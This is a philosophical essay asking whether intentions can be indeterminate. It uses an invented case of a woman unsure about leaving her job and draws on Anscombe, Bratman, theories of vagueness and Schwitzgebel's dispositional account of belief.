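# Indeterminate Intentions: When Behaviour Leaves Open Whether an Agent Has a Goal

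## Intentions and the evidence for them

An intention is the state of being set on doing something or bringing something about. People attribute intentions to one another all the time, as when they judge that a neighbour is going out to post a letter or that a colleague means to retire. These judgements usually rest on what the person has said and done, and they are usually easy to make. But people sometimes behave in ways that only partly fit an intention, and philosophers disagree about these cases. Some hold that the person either has the intention or lacks it, and that onlookers do not know which. Others hold that in some of these cases no fact settles the question. The same disagreement now arises when researchers ask what objective, if any, an AI system pursues.

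In an invented case, Ada tells a friend that she is leaving her job, and that week she updates her CV. She then declines an interview at another firm, and at the end of the month she renews her parking permit at the office. Someone who thinks she intends to leave has to explain why she renewed the permit, while someone who thinks she doesn't has to explain why she updated her CV and suppose that what she told her friend was untrue or is now out of date.

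### Three uses of one word

Ada's case is difficult partly because "intention" has several uses, and the case is clear on some of them and unclear on others. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished three. People express intentions for the future ("I am going to resign in June"). They do things intentionally, as Ada did when she typed up her CV. And they do one thing with the further intention of doing another, as Ada may have updated her CV with the intention of finding a new job. Anscombe calls it "implausible to say that the word is equivocal", in the way that "bank" is, and warns that an account based on only one use will probably be false of the others. *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention* (Melamed, 2020) starts from this passage.

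We need not doubt that Ada acted intentionally each time. Anscombe's test is whether the question "Why?" applies to the action, in roughly the sense that asks for a person's reasons. The action still counts as intentional if the person answers "For no particular reason", but the question does not apply if she answers "I did not know I was doing that". So if the car park renews permits automatically and Ada never noticed, the renewal is not evidence of her intentions. If she did notice, the doubt is about her further intention in updating the CV (to get a new job, or only to see what she might earn elsewhere) and her intention for the future.

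An intention for the future can exist before anyone has acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. Some followers of Anscombe disagree, including Michael Thompson, who holds that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little progress one has made. The encyclopedia replies that preparing differs from beginning, since a person may buy flour and eggs with the intention of baking and not turn on the oven until the following week. Ada's CV looks like this kind of preparation. On either view, the fact that she has taken few steps towards leaving does not show that she has no intention of leaving.

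### Wanting, predicting and foreseeing

Philosophers of action mostly agree that whoever intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense in which a person who acts reluctantly, out of duty, still wants to do the duty. But a person can want to do something without intending to do it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes wanting to play basketball today and wanting to finish a paper today while knowing that there is no time for both. Wanting both is ordinary and isn't irrational, but intending both with the same knowledge would be. Similarly, Ada can want to go and want to stay. She can even want to go more than she wants to stay and still not be set on going, because even her strongest desire may not commit her to acting on it. A minority of philosophers reduce intention to desire plus beliefs about means. On their view, the question about Ada is what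 she wants and what she expects the CV to achieve, which is hardly easier to answer.

A goal, or objective, is a still weaker notion. It is an outcome that a system's behaviour works towards, whether or not the system has intentions in the full human sense. In Melamed's example, a cat lies in wait for a pigeon. We can say that the cat's behaviour has a goal without deciding whether cats are ever set on anything as people are. The notion applies to people too. Ada's behaviour over the month might tend towards securing a safe salary while keeping the option to leave, although she has never settled on any such policy.

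Intending also differs from predicting, though the same sentence can express either. Anscombe's example is "I am going to fail this exam." Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains the difference by what the speaker would offer in support. A student who answers "I've failed every other one in this class" has given evidence, and was predicting, while one who answers "I really want to annoy my parents" has given a reason for finding failure attractive, and was expressing an intention. Ada's "I'm leaving" could also be either, and it is a prediction if she supports it by saying that the firm is closing her department.

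Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. Paul Grice pointed out that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd, and some philosophers conclude that intention does require this belief. Bratman's counterexample is an absent-minded cyclist who plans to stop at the bookstore on the way home but does not believe that he will, because he knows he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once on the bike. The example seems right as far as it goes, so Ada's doubts about her own follow-through would not by themselves show that she lacks the intention.

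People also don't always intend the side effects they foresee. A marathon runner knows that the race will wear down her sneakers, but normally she does not intend to wear them down. Bratman takes her lack of planning as a sign of this. If she intended to reach the track by nine, she would work out how to get there, but she doesn't work out how to wear down her sneakers. Similarly, Ada may foresee that her resignation will leave her team short-handed without intending that it should.

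The classification gets harder when the side effect matters. Anscombe imagined a man whose job is to pump water into a house. He learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping because, he says, he is only doing his job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he does not intend to poison them. Anscombe held that his answer is not among those by which she defined intentional action. The two accounts disagree about whether he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, but they could still agree that he did not set out to poison them.

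Bratman has a separate argument, relevant to Ada, that people can do a thing intentionally without intending that very thing. A player works two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Each shot is difficult, so trying for both is a sensible way to improve the odds of hitting one. Suppose the player hits target 1, by skill and in the way they were trying to. The player seems to have hit it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit it, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit target 2, and so had two intentions that they knew could not both succeed. That would be irrational, but the player is not irrational. Bratman concludes that the player intended something weaker, such as to *try* for each.

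Hugh McCann objected that this posits more intention-like states than necessary. One alternative is that the player intends both and the demand for consistency can sometimes be overridden. Another is that the player has partial intentions, analogous to partial beliefs. All three descriptions would also fit Ada if she were hedging by keeping both an updated CV and a parking permit.

### Bratman's roles

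In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions in advance instead of deciding when the time comes. People often lack time to deliberate at the moment of action, and they have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. An intention formed in advance helps with both, provided that it plays certain roles in the person's thought and conduct. Bratman proposes to understand intention through those roles.

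Bratman's example is his own intention to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The intention means he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would conflict with his plan to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he has to choose between a cab and a bus on speed, convenience and cost. The limousine is ruled out by a standard Bratman calls strong consistency, which requires that it be possible for all of a person's plans to succeed together in a world where that person's beliefs are true.

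Two more features of intentions make this possible. An intention normally controls what the person does when the time comes, so someone who plans to take a cab at six will at least try to get one when they see that it is six. Intentions also resist reconsideration. Someone who has decided to go to the theatre usually will not rethink the whole evening if the tickets are somewhat more expensive than expected.

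People also keep track of whether an intention is succeeding and try again when an attempt fails. This role is prominent in the work of the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who built a formal theory on Bratman's ideas in 1990. The summary *Cohen and Levesque* (1994) gives their central definition, that of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* when two conditions hold:

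1. The agent has the goal that *p* eventually becomes true, and believes that *p* is not true now.
2. The agent will not drop the goal before coming to believe either that *p* has become true or that it never will.

Ada has done a little about the means of leaving her job. She has updated her CV, which is a step towards a new job, but she could also have done that for a promotion or for no particular reason. There is no sign that she has worked out when to give notice or how to pay the rent between jobs. An intention to leave might have controlled her conduct over the interview, but it did not, unless she had no reason to want the job on offer.

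The permit seems to break the rule against incompatible plans, but whether it does depends on her beliefs. If she expects to be at the office until the autumn, she needs somewhere to park until then, so the plans are compatible. If she has paid for a year, with no refund, and thinks she will be gone in a month, they clash. The four facts are not evidence for or against tracking. It would help to know whether she answered any other advertisements after turning this one down.

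Suppose Ada let the matter drop while believing she could still leave. Then she had no persistent goal by Cohen and Levesque's definition. That standard looks too strict for people. Bratman allows a person to reconsider when a relevant belief *or desire* changes, and Ada may have come to like the job better after the lunch. In that case, she did intend to leave and later gave up that intention.

Consistency is a requirement of reason, but people don't always meet it. Bratman grants that someone could intend to hit both targets, though that person would be open to criticism. So even if the permit and the resignation clearly clash, Ada may not intend to leave, or she may intend to leave and have been muddled about parking.

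### Kinds of evidence

The first evidence of what people intend is what they do, and often it is enough. Anscombe remarked that anyone who saw her sitting in a chair writing would know at once that this was what she was doing, and Speaks adds that most such descriptions of what people are doing also give their intentions. Observation works less well for leaving a job, which takes months and can't be recognised at a glance. An onlooker can see that Ada is editing a CV but not why.

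What an agent says can provide evidence that her behaviour does not. Ada's remark to her friend has an authority that a colleague's guess about her lacks, although philosophers dispute how much. Anscombe asked whether the man at the pump could determine his intentions just by announcing them.

People's behaviour often reveals more about their intentions when something gets in their way than when all goes smoothly. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a person with full arms struggling to open a cabinet door. Small children recognise the goal from the failing attempt, without being told, and open the door. Ada has declined one opportunity but has so far met no obstacle of this kind, and declining one opportunity shows less than giving up after a setback would.

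An agent's past behaviour affects how much the other evidence counts. If Ada has announced her departure every spring for six years, her friend will discount the announcement. The friend will also discount the permit if Ada left her last two jobs in the same way, including the permit.

That leaves inner states, such as a feeling of resolve, a silent "that's it, I'm going", or relief at the thought of handing in the letter. Anscombe thought that we should look first at what a man actually does. She also explained why inner states can seem to be the real answer and everything else only a clue to it. A man can form an intention and do nothing about it, so it seems that the intention must be purely interior and that what he does must be the last thing to look at.

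Speaks finds this disappointing if it is an argument from how people find out about intentions. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on the blips. He prefers to read her as claiming that one cannot understand intending an action without first understanding acting intentionally. The objection is fair, and how to interpret a mixed record depends on whether the comparison with electrons holds. If Ada's behaviour is only evidence of her intention, as blips are of an electron, a mixed record is just a poor signal. But if behaving and reasoning in certain ways is part of having an intention, as Bratman's roles suggest, a mixed record might mean that the intention itself is only partly there.

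### Borderline cases

Ordinary words already have cases of that second sort. A man with no hair on his head is bald, and a man with a full head of hair is not. Between them are men with thinning crowns about whom competent speakers hesitate, or disagree, or say "sort of". These are borderline cases of baldness: the concept neither clearly applies to them nor clearly fails to apply. Counting does not help. Someone who knew the number, length and position of every hair on such a man's head could hesitate just as much as someone across the room. (Whether there is nonetheless a sharp cut-off that nobody can find is something on which theories of vagueness differ.)

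The companions of a man in a hat may not know whether he is bald, but he need not be a borderline case, since taking off the hat could settle the question. Ada's friend may likewise lack only a few facts about job advertisements and the terms of the permit. Or the friend could learn all of that, and Ada's private thoughts as well, and still not know what to say.

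## Unknown intentions and indeterminate intentions

There are four reasons Ada's friend might be unable to say whether Ada intends to leave her job. The friend may lack evidence that is still available. The evidence may be gone for good, even though there is a fact about whether Ada intends to leave. The concept of intention may not settle a case like Ada's. Or Ada may have left open exactly what she intends. A claim is *underdetermined* when the evidence neither establishes it nor rules it out, though there may still be a fact about whether it is true. A question is *indeterminate* when no fact settles it.

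### Four reasons for not knowing

Usually the friend could get the missing evidence, for instance by asking Ada why she turned down the interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls such cases borderline only relative to one way of settling them. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can still calculate his body mass index. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible method of inquiry could settle.

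Sometimes a person had an intention but the evidence of it is gone. Suppose Ada decided to resign on the train home one evening, told nobody, and hit her head the next morning before acting on it. She recovered with no memory of that week, so nobody, including Ada, can now find out what she had decided. But she did intend to resign, and without the accident she would have handed in her notice by lunchtime.

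Now suppose that the friend knows everything there is to know about Ada. Ada would accept a good offer if one arrived, but she isn't looking for one. She has thought about her notice period but not about the rent. On Sunday evenings she feels sure that she is going, and by Tuesday she has usually stopped thinking about it. It seems that more facts would not settle whether she intends to leave, as with the man with thinning hair. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr 2003) contrasts questions of this kind, such as whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", with the question whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, which we hesitate to answer only because we are ignorant. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* similarly claims that some states are borderline beliefs and that an account of belief has to allow for them.

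Finally, Ada may be firmly set on leaving without having settled what would count as leaving. Her employer owns a sister company across the river, and she has never thought about whether moving there would carry out her intention. If someone asked, she might answer either way. Charles Sanders Peirce defined vagueness in much these terms in a 1902 dictionary entry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He called a proposition vague when it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether the speaker, had he considered certain possibilities, would have taken the proposition to allow or exclude them. Anscombe also counted vagueness among the salient features of intention. In *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality*, Place describes this as vagueness within a concept, not at its boundaries, and argues that purely physical dispositions have it too.

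Unsettled content is different from general content. Suppose Ada intends to leave some time this year but has no month in mind. Then she doesn't intend to leave in June, and she doesn't intend to stay past June either. The question whether she intends to leave in June therefore has a definite answer, unlike the question about the sister company.

### Theories of vagueness applied to Ada

Suppose Ada is an absolute borderline case. Philosophers disagree about what that means. In *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy*, Williams (2008) wonders whether the bluey-green chair he is sitting on is blue. People's usage of "blue" may not fix exactly when the word applies. There may be a fact about whether the chair is blue that he doesn't know, even though he knows its exact shade. Or the world itself may not settle whether it is blue. Each diagnosis has a counterpart for Ada, and some philosophers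 add that statements can be true to a degree.

One way to compare these theories is by how they treat the sentence "Either Ada intends to leave or she does not", which is an instance of the law of *excluded middle*. This law is easy to confuse with *bivalence*, the principle that every statement is either true or false, but some theorists accept one and reject the other.

Epistemicists accept both principles. They hold that Ada either intends to leave or does not, that one of the two statements is true, and that nobody can know which. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson explains this ignorance by how words get their meanings. The meaning of "bald" depends on how people use the word. If people had used it very slightly differently, it would have had a slightly more demanding meaning, which he writes as "bald*", and no speaker could have told the difference. We can say the same about "intends".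 Suppose Ada just meets the actual standard for intending to leave but just misses the slightly stricter standard for intending* to leave. Her friend correctly believes that the sentence "Ada intends to leave" is true. But if English usage had been minutely different, the friend would have believed the same sentence for the same reasons and been wrong. Knowledge requires that one could not easily have been wrong in this way, so the friend doesn't know that the sentence is true.

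This hidden fact is unlike the forgotten decision on the train. The friend knows everything about Ada's mind but not exactly where the boundary of "intends" lies, and learning that would not help her predict whether Ada will be at her desk in October. So epistemicism gives little support to the suspicion that Ada has secretly made up her mind.

The usual complaint is that no such line exists. If it did, then in a series of a thousand Adas, each very slightly more resolved than the one before, one would have to be the first who intends to leave. The survey *Vagueness*, written for a Routledge companion, compares this with a lottery. People readily accept that one ticket will win, though they can't know which, but they don't readily accept that there is a first Ada who intends to leave. Williamson's account of why nobody could identify her doesn't explain this difference. Watson (2026), in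 *Vagueness*, replies that epistemicists can do without sharp borderlines, because the cases a word applies to might be scattered among those it doesn't apply to. This seems to allow a slightly more resolved Ada to lack an intention that a less resolved one has, which is also hard to believe.

**Supervaluationism.** Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. A *sharpening* makes a vague concept exact, and it is acceptable if it gets the clear cases right and respects the concept's links with other concepts. Bratman's roles for intention suggest some candidates. On one sharpening, Ada intends to leave if she has taken a step towards leaving and has not dropped the idea. On another, the plan must also control what she does when a chance to leave comes up. Assuming she hasn't dropped the idea and the interview was a real chance, she meets the first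 standard but not the second.

Fine counts a statement as true if it is true on every sharpening and false if it is false on every sharpening. "Ada intends to leave" is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. But "Either Ada intends to leave or she does not" is true, because on each sharpening one of its halves is true. Fine therefore keeps the law of excluded middle but gives up bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

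It is odd for an "either–or" statement to be true when neither half is. Fine defends this by analogy with ambiguity. If John has gone to the river bank to fish and has not been near the bank that holds his money, "Either John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both readings of "bank", although neither half is true on both.

Fine's account also preserves logical connections between borderline statements. He imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both borderline, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening makes both halves true. "Ada intends to leave and has not made up her mind whether to leave" looks false for the same reason, even if each half is borderline.

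The main problem with calling an intention indeterminate is that it requires giving up part of the ordinary notion of truth. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, discusses an argument of Williamson's that starts from a principle most people would grant, that "Ada intends to leave" is true if and only if Ada intends to leave. Suppose that neither this sentence nor its negation, "Ada does not intend to leave", is true. Then, by the principle, Ada does not intend to leave, and it is also not the case that she does not intend to leave, which is a contradiction. Supervaluationists can escape by denying that the principle holds for truth as they define it. Wright is not persuaded by epistemicism, and thinks philosophers should keep looking for a coherent account of real indeterminacy.

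Degree theorists give each statement a degree of truth from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). Under a common set of rules, the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, an "and" statement takes the lower degree of its two parts, and an "or" statement takes the higher. If "Ada intends to leave" is true to degree 0.6, then "Ada does not intend to leave" is true to degree 0.4. "Either she does or she does not" gets 0.6, so it isn't wholly true. "She does and she does not" gets 0.4, though many people object that it ought to get 0. It is also hard to say what would make the degree 0.6 rather than 0.61. Some theorists define a statement's degree as the proportion of sharpenings (ways of making its vague terms precise) on which it is true, which gives the "either–or" statement 1 and the contradiction 0.

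The degree to which it is true that someone intends something is different from the strength of their resolve. A man who is 1.8 metres tall has an exact height, but the word "tall" applies to him only to a degree. Similarly, Ada's resolve might have a definite strength even though "intends" applies to her only to a degree.

Hartry Field goes further and, according to the survey *Vagueness*, would have us reject "Harry is bald or he isn't" when Harry is a borderline case. He would not have us accept its negation, which is inconsistent in the logic he uses. In Ada's case, this means rejecting both answers and also the claim that one of them must be right.

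**Metaphysical indeterminacy.** Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, think that the world itself can be unsettled. In their example, Fred is a foetus at an intermediate stage of development, and they suppose it is indeterminate whether he has the cognitive capacities that would make him a person. On their view, there are two possible states of affairs, one in which Fred is a person and one in which he is not, and it is unsettled which obtains. They do not give him a third status between the two.

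On this view, Ada would not half-intend to leave. Barnes and Williams reason about such cases using possible worlds, understood as complete representations of how things might be. Ada intends to leave in one of these worlds but not in another. Neither world determinately misrepresents reality. Exactly one is correct, but it is unsettled which. Barnes and Williams therefore keep both excluded middle and bivalence, as epistemicists do, but they do not claim that anyone is ignorant of anything.

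*How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory* (2015) objects that these worlds are only sets of sentences, so people who locate all vagueness in language could accept the whole theory. But Barnes and Williams offer the worlds as an aid to reasoning, not as an analysis of unsettledness, which they take to be basic. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the view is unintelligible, though it doesn't show that any intention is indeterminate in this way.

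They also suggest a rough test for whether the indeterminacy is in the world, which is to ask whether anything would remain unsettled if all the relevant words were exact. In Ada's Sunday-evening case, once we fix exactly how much looking, planning and steadiness "intends" requires, the facts about her seem to settle whether she has the intention. So the indeterminacy in a case like hers is probably in the concept rather than in the world.

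Epistemicists, supervaluationists, and Barnes and Williams all accept that either Ada intends to leave or she does not. So accepting this claim does not by itself show that there is a hidden fact about Ada.

### From no evidence to no fact

Some philosophers would reach indeterminacy by a shorter route, which doesn't depend on a theory of vagueness:

1. No possible behavioural evidence decides whether Ada intends to leave.
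2. Facts about intention cannot outrun all possible behavioural evidence.
3. So there is no fact about whether Ada intends to leave.

If the conclusion means that Ada neither intends to leave nor fails to intend it, it is a contradiction. As *Unshadowed Anti-Realism* explains, the philosopher Michael Dummett held that we are entitled to assume that every statement is determinately true or false only if truth can go beyond what we could recognise, and he argued that it can't. But he also held that no statement is neither true nor false. His reasoning would therefore leave us without the right to assume that there is a fact about whether Ada intends to leave, which is weaker than knowing that there isn't one. The stronger conclusion, that nothing settles whether she intends to leave, follows only if the second premise is that some possible evidence would show whatever settled it.

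The first premise is difficult to establish because it concerns all possible evidence, including what Ada would do if her firm offered her a two-year contract or a rival offered to double her salary. Her friend has seen only one month of her behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of people giving up on a question too early. One can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though the question sounds unanswerable. Many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. A test of someone's intentions can also change those intentions. If Ada accepts the rival's offer, she may have formed the intention on the spot.

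Observing a wider range of an animal's behaviour can help settle what it wants. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett 1993) describes an animal that snaps up flies and sometimes snaps up a fly-sized bit of bark blown past by the wind. The animal might think each time that it is getting a fly, and sometimes be mistaken. It might think "fly" when it gets a fly and "bark" when it gets bark. It might always think only that it is getting one or the other, or only that it is getting something small and dark. The snapping alone fits all of these possibilities. But if the animal also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, there is reason to say that it wants flies and snaps at bark by mistake.

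Bennett's general advice is to look for situations in which the rival interpretations predict different behaviour. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry and its companions climb trees. It may want them to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb. To support the richer interpretation, one needs cases in which the cry is likely to make the others think there is a leopard but unlikely to make them climb. One could test Ada's reason for updating her CV in the same way. If she only wanted a pay rise, she should lose interest in other jobs once she has it, but if she wants to leave the firm, she should keep looking.

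Sometimes the wider search finds nothing. Suppose the animal has no other dealings with flies or bark, but is complex enough in other ways for us to credit it with beliefs. Bennett says we could appeal to its evolution or its health, or credit it with the undemanding belief about something small and dark. Or we could say the behaviour probably deserves a description in terms of beliefs and wants "but we can't decide how". He thinks the choice doesn't matter much, because we can learn enough about the animal's beliefs and errors from the rest of its behaviour.

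Bennett considers the case where no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, and asks whether one of the two must still be right. Daniel Dennett, who regards belief and desire as patterns that show up when we predict a creature's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, answers no. Bennett agrees, so he doesn't take "we can't decide" to imply a hidden answer. He says he doesn't know how much indeterminacy there is.

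Critics will say that this is verificationism, the doctrine that a statement has no meaning, or no truth value, unless observation could in principle confirm or refute it. As a general doctrine, verificationism looks wrong, because Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, although nobody can now find out how many. Ada's forgotten decision looks like another counterexample.

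This charge has two answers. The first is that the premise concerns *possible* evidence. If Ada had not hit her head, she would have resigned by lunchtime, so in that sense evidence of her decision was possible. The second answer applies only to the mind and draws on Bennett's remarks about context.

Bennett holds that an animal's relations to its surroundings, including how it would move in other circumstances, help determine what it believes and wants, and are not merely evidence of it. If the same is true of intention, Speaks's comparison with electrons fails, and the second premise follows from a view about what intentions are, without any general doctrine about meaning.

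Even so, the premise that intentions depend only on behaviour is probably too strong. A person can resolve something silently, and two people with the same outward dispositions might differ in what they have privately concluded. Bennett's animals don't raise this problem as sharply, since they cannot talk and nobody supposes that they deliberate about resigning. An argument that did not rely on this premise would be better.

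### Replacing evidence with what makes attributions true

Such an argument drops evidence altogether:

1. All the facts that could make it true or false that Ada intends to leave (her dispositions, her inner states, her history and so on) leave both answers open.
2. Nothing else could settle the question.
3. So nothing settles it.

Nimtz (2005) calls an interpretation of a language correct if it is compatible with all the facts that determine what the words mean. On his definition, reference is indeterminate if many fundamentally different interpretations are correct. Quine and Davidson wanted to establish this kind of indeterminacy, which is defined without mentioning what anyone could find out.

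The charge of verificationism no longer applies. Ada's state of mind on the train that evening is one of the facts that count, and it determined what she intended, even though nobody can now find out what it was. Her decision is therefore not a counterexample.

If there are private acts of resolve, they belong on the list too, but adding them doesn't guarantee an answer. Someone might object that such an act is either present or absent, but an inner act can also be half-hearted or unclear. Bennett asks whether a strict Cartesian, who thinks of the mind as a private inner realm, might also accept that some thoughts are vague.

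Epistemicists have a better objection, which is that the facts about Ada, together with the facts about how people use "intends", fix an answer. On their view, both answers seem open only because nobody can tell exactly where "intends" stops applying. Nothing about Ada could refute them, because the dispute is about how words get their meanings, and both sides can agree on everything she thinks, feels and would do.

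### Blurred evidence and blurred facts

A confused record does not have to mean that the intention itself is confused. An example from Fine helps show why. If someone presses a hand against their eyes and "sees stars", their report "I see many stars" could be a vague description of a precise experience, or a precise description of a vague one.

Ada's month could likewise have a precise explanation. Suppose she has already signed a contract to start with a competitor in the autumn. She turned down the interview because she no longer needed it, and she renewed the permit because she has to park until then and doesn't want her manager to suspect anything. She definitely intends to leave. The record looked mixed only because her friend hadn't seen the contract.

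The case of Ada on Sunday evenings is the reverse. Her friend could have a complete diary of her thoughts and an accurate list of the offers she would accept, both entirely clear, and still not know whether to say that she intends to leave. Wittgenstein called this sort of uncertainty "constitutional", because it comes from our mental concepts and not from missing evidence. The friend could decide that "intends to leave" will now require having chosen a date. Ada has not chosen one, so by that definition she does not intend to leave, but this answers a slightly different question from the one the friend began with.

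## Behaviour that partly fits an intention

On a Sunday evening Ada is partly like someone who intends to leave her job and partly like someone who doesn't. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) built a theory of belief around people in a similar position, whom he describes as in between believing something and not believing it. He thinks a full description of how such people would act, think and feel leaves no further question about what they really believe. If the same is true of intention, Ada's friend is not missing a fact about her. Critics reply that a belief is something stored in the mind, and that mixed behaviour only shows that other things also affect what people do.

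### Matching a stereotype

A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. A *dispositional stereotype* is the cluster of tendencies that people associate with a trait or state of mind. Hot-tempered people tend to get angry at small provocations and to cool off slowly after a fight, and Schwitzgebel thinks that being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting that description. He treats belief in the same way. People who believe that there is beer in the fridge tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, feel surprised if they find none, and infer that there is beer in the house. On his view, someone has the belief if they match this stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient, though some are more central than others. The stereotype includes private experiences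 and inferences as well as outward behaviour.

Some departures from the stereotype don't count against the belief. Joe may be too stingy to offer a guest a beer, or even to admit that he has any. Other departures are harder to excuse. If Joe's fridge is full of Budweiser and he doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer, it is unclear whether he believes that there is beer in his fridge. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates good excuses from bad ones, but *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* suggests that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless.

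His main cases are people who depart from a stereotype without a good excuse. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would withdraw the generalisation if that word came to mind, but usually it doesn't. Geraldine sincerely denies to a friend over lunch that her son smokes marijuana, although he does. But when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she grows suspicious and sees through his excuses.

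Schwitzgebel later added Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. An insightful comment still surprises her more when it comes from a black student. He also added Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be shut for a month, but drives towards it the next two mornings.

Schwitzgebel claims that someone could know everything about Ellen and Geraldine and still be unable to classify them. Once we have described their dispositions, he writes, "There are no further facts to report." He explicitly declines to infer that there is no fact about what they believe from the claim that nobody can know it, which would be a bad inference. But his argument relies on his view of what belief is. Someone with another view could accept every detail about Geraldine and still think that there is more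 to find out.

He allows that a simple answer may be enough for a particular purpose. We can say that Ellen believes the generalisation if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish nouns, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. The best short description of her state of mind depends on our interests, even though her state of mind stays the same.

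### Extending the account to intention

These cases all concern belief, so applying the account to Ada extends it to intention. Schwitzgebel favours this extension. His *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) offers an "entirely general" account and lists intending among the attitudes it covers.

We can take most of the stereotype for intending to leave from Bratman's roles, such as working out the means and not reconsidering the decision every week. The stereotype also includes experiences, such as impatience at a delay or a jolt on learning that a colleague has included her in next year's project.

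Ada matches some of this. She has thought about her notice period but not about the rent, and her Sunday conviction usually fades by Tuesday. On the extended account, that description already answers the question about her intention. Her manager can reasonably treat her as leaving when deciding whether to train a deputy, and a recruiter with no job good enough to tempt her can reasonably treat her as staying.

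The criticisms that people could fairly make of Ada are also mixed. Aaron Zimmerman argued that it would be out of place to call someone like Ben ignorant or to try to persuade him by argument, and concluded that such people don't have the false belief. Schwitzgebel replies that other criticisms suit Ben well enough, such as that he stupidly thought the bridge was still open. If Ada is at the same desk in two years, her friend could tease her for never following through, but could hardly accuse her of breaking a resolution.

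We should be slower, though, to call an intention in-between than a belief. A decision can leave someone with a definite intention that they later forget to carry out, and beliefs seldom begin with an event like that. Suppose that Ben, on reading the email, decided to take the other route. As he drives towards the bridge, it may be unclear what he believes about it, but he seems to have had a definite intention that habit defeated, like Bratman's absent-minded cyclist. So whether Ada's case is in-between may depend on whether she ever decided to change her route.

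It also matters whether Ada is still deliberating. Ellen and Geraldine strike Schwitzgebel as somewhat confused, but he concedes in a blog post, *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), that there seems to be nothing wrong with being an in-between extravert. There is also nothing wrong with being undecided about a job, but someone who is still weighing up whether to leave clearly does not yet intend to leave. Ada is a harder case only because on some evenings she treats the matter as settled.

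### The stored-state reply

Representationalists hold that believing something involves having a mental representation with that content that plays the right part in the person's thinking. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, attributes a strong version of this view to Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. In their version, apart from brief or rare exceptions, a representation is either present or absent, not, say, 23% present. The parallel view of intention is that Ada either has a plan to leave stored in her mind or doesn't, whatever she does on Tuesdays.

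Mixed behaviour then needs another explanation. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, start from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between failing to store a belief and failing to access it. A stored belief may not affect what a person does, because the person is tired or distracted or because only some of their mental systems can use it.

Moore and Botterill think Schwitzgebel has grouped together several different conditions. In their view, someone who can no longer recall, twenty years after university, that an old friend's name is Konstantin, but can pick it out from a list, still has the belief and has trouble retrieving it. Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power but does not defend religion in debates. He probably has two conflicting beliefs, and his surroundings affect which one guides him. Ben consciously believes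 the bridge is shut, but an old habit or a belief outside his awareness takes over when he is half asleep. They give a similar explanation for a version of Juliet's case about beauty. They cite blindsight as evidence that the mind has such separate streams of processing. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can steer around objects there.

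Ada might have decided to leave months ago and lose sight of the decision in a busy week. She might have one plan to leave and another to stay, with Sunday evenings prompting the first and the office prompting the second. Or she might have a plan to leave and have renewed her permit out of habit. These explanations lead to different predictions, which gives them an advantage over a bare list of her tendencies. Schwitzgebel can use them too, since he thinks describing a mixed profile should lead us to ask what produces it.

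But this reply doesn't guarantee a yes-or-no answer. Moore and Botterill note that a representation might operate every day or once in a lifetime, and might influence the whole mind or only one system. They accept some vagueness about how often or how widely it must operate before a person "really believes" something, and see no need for a rule. Schwitzgebel had already granted in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that representationalists can allow in-between cases, because a representation can play only part of its usual role. He blamed the yes-or-no picture on metaphors such as the "belief box". So a plan to leave could definitely be stored in Ada's mind while it remained unclear whether she intends to leave. To rule that out, a representationalist would have to add that storing the plan is enough for intending, and Moore and Botterill reject the corresponding claim about belief.

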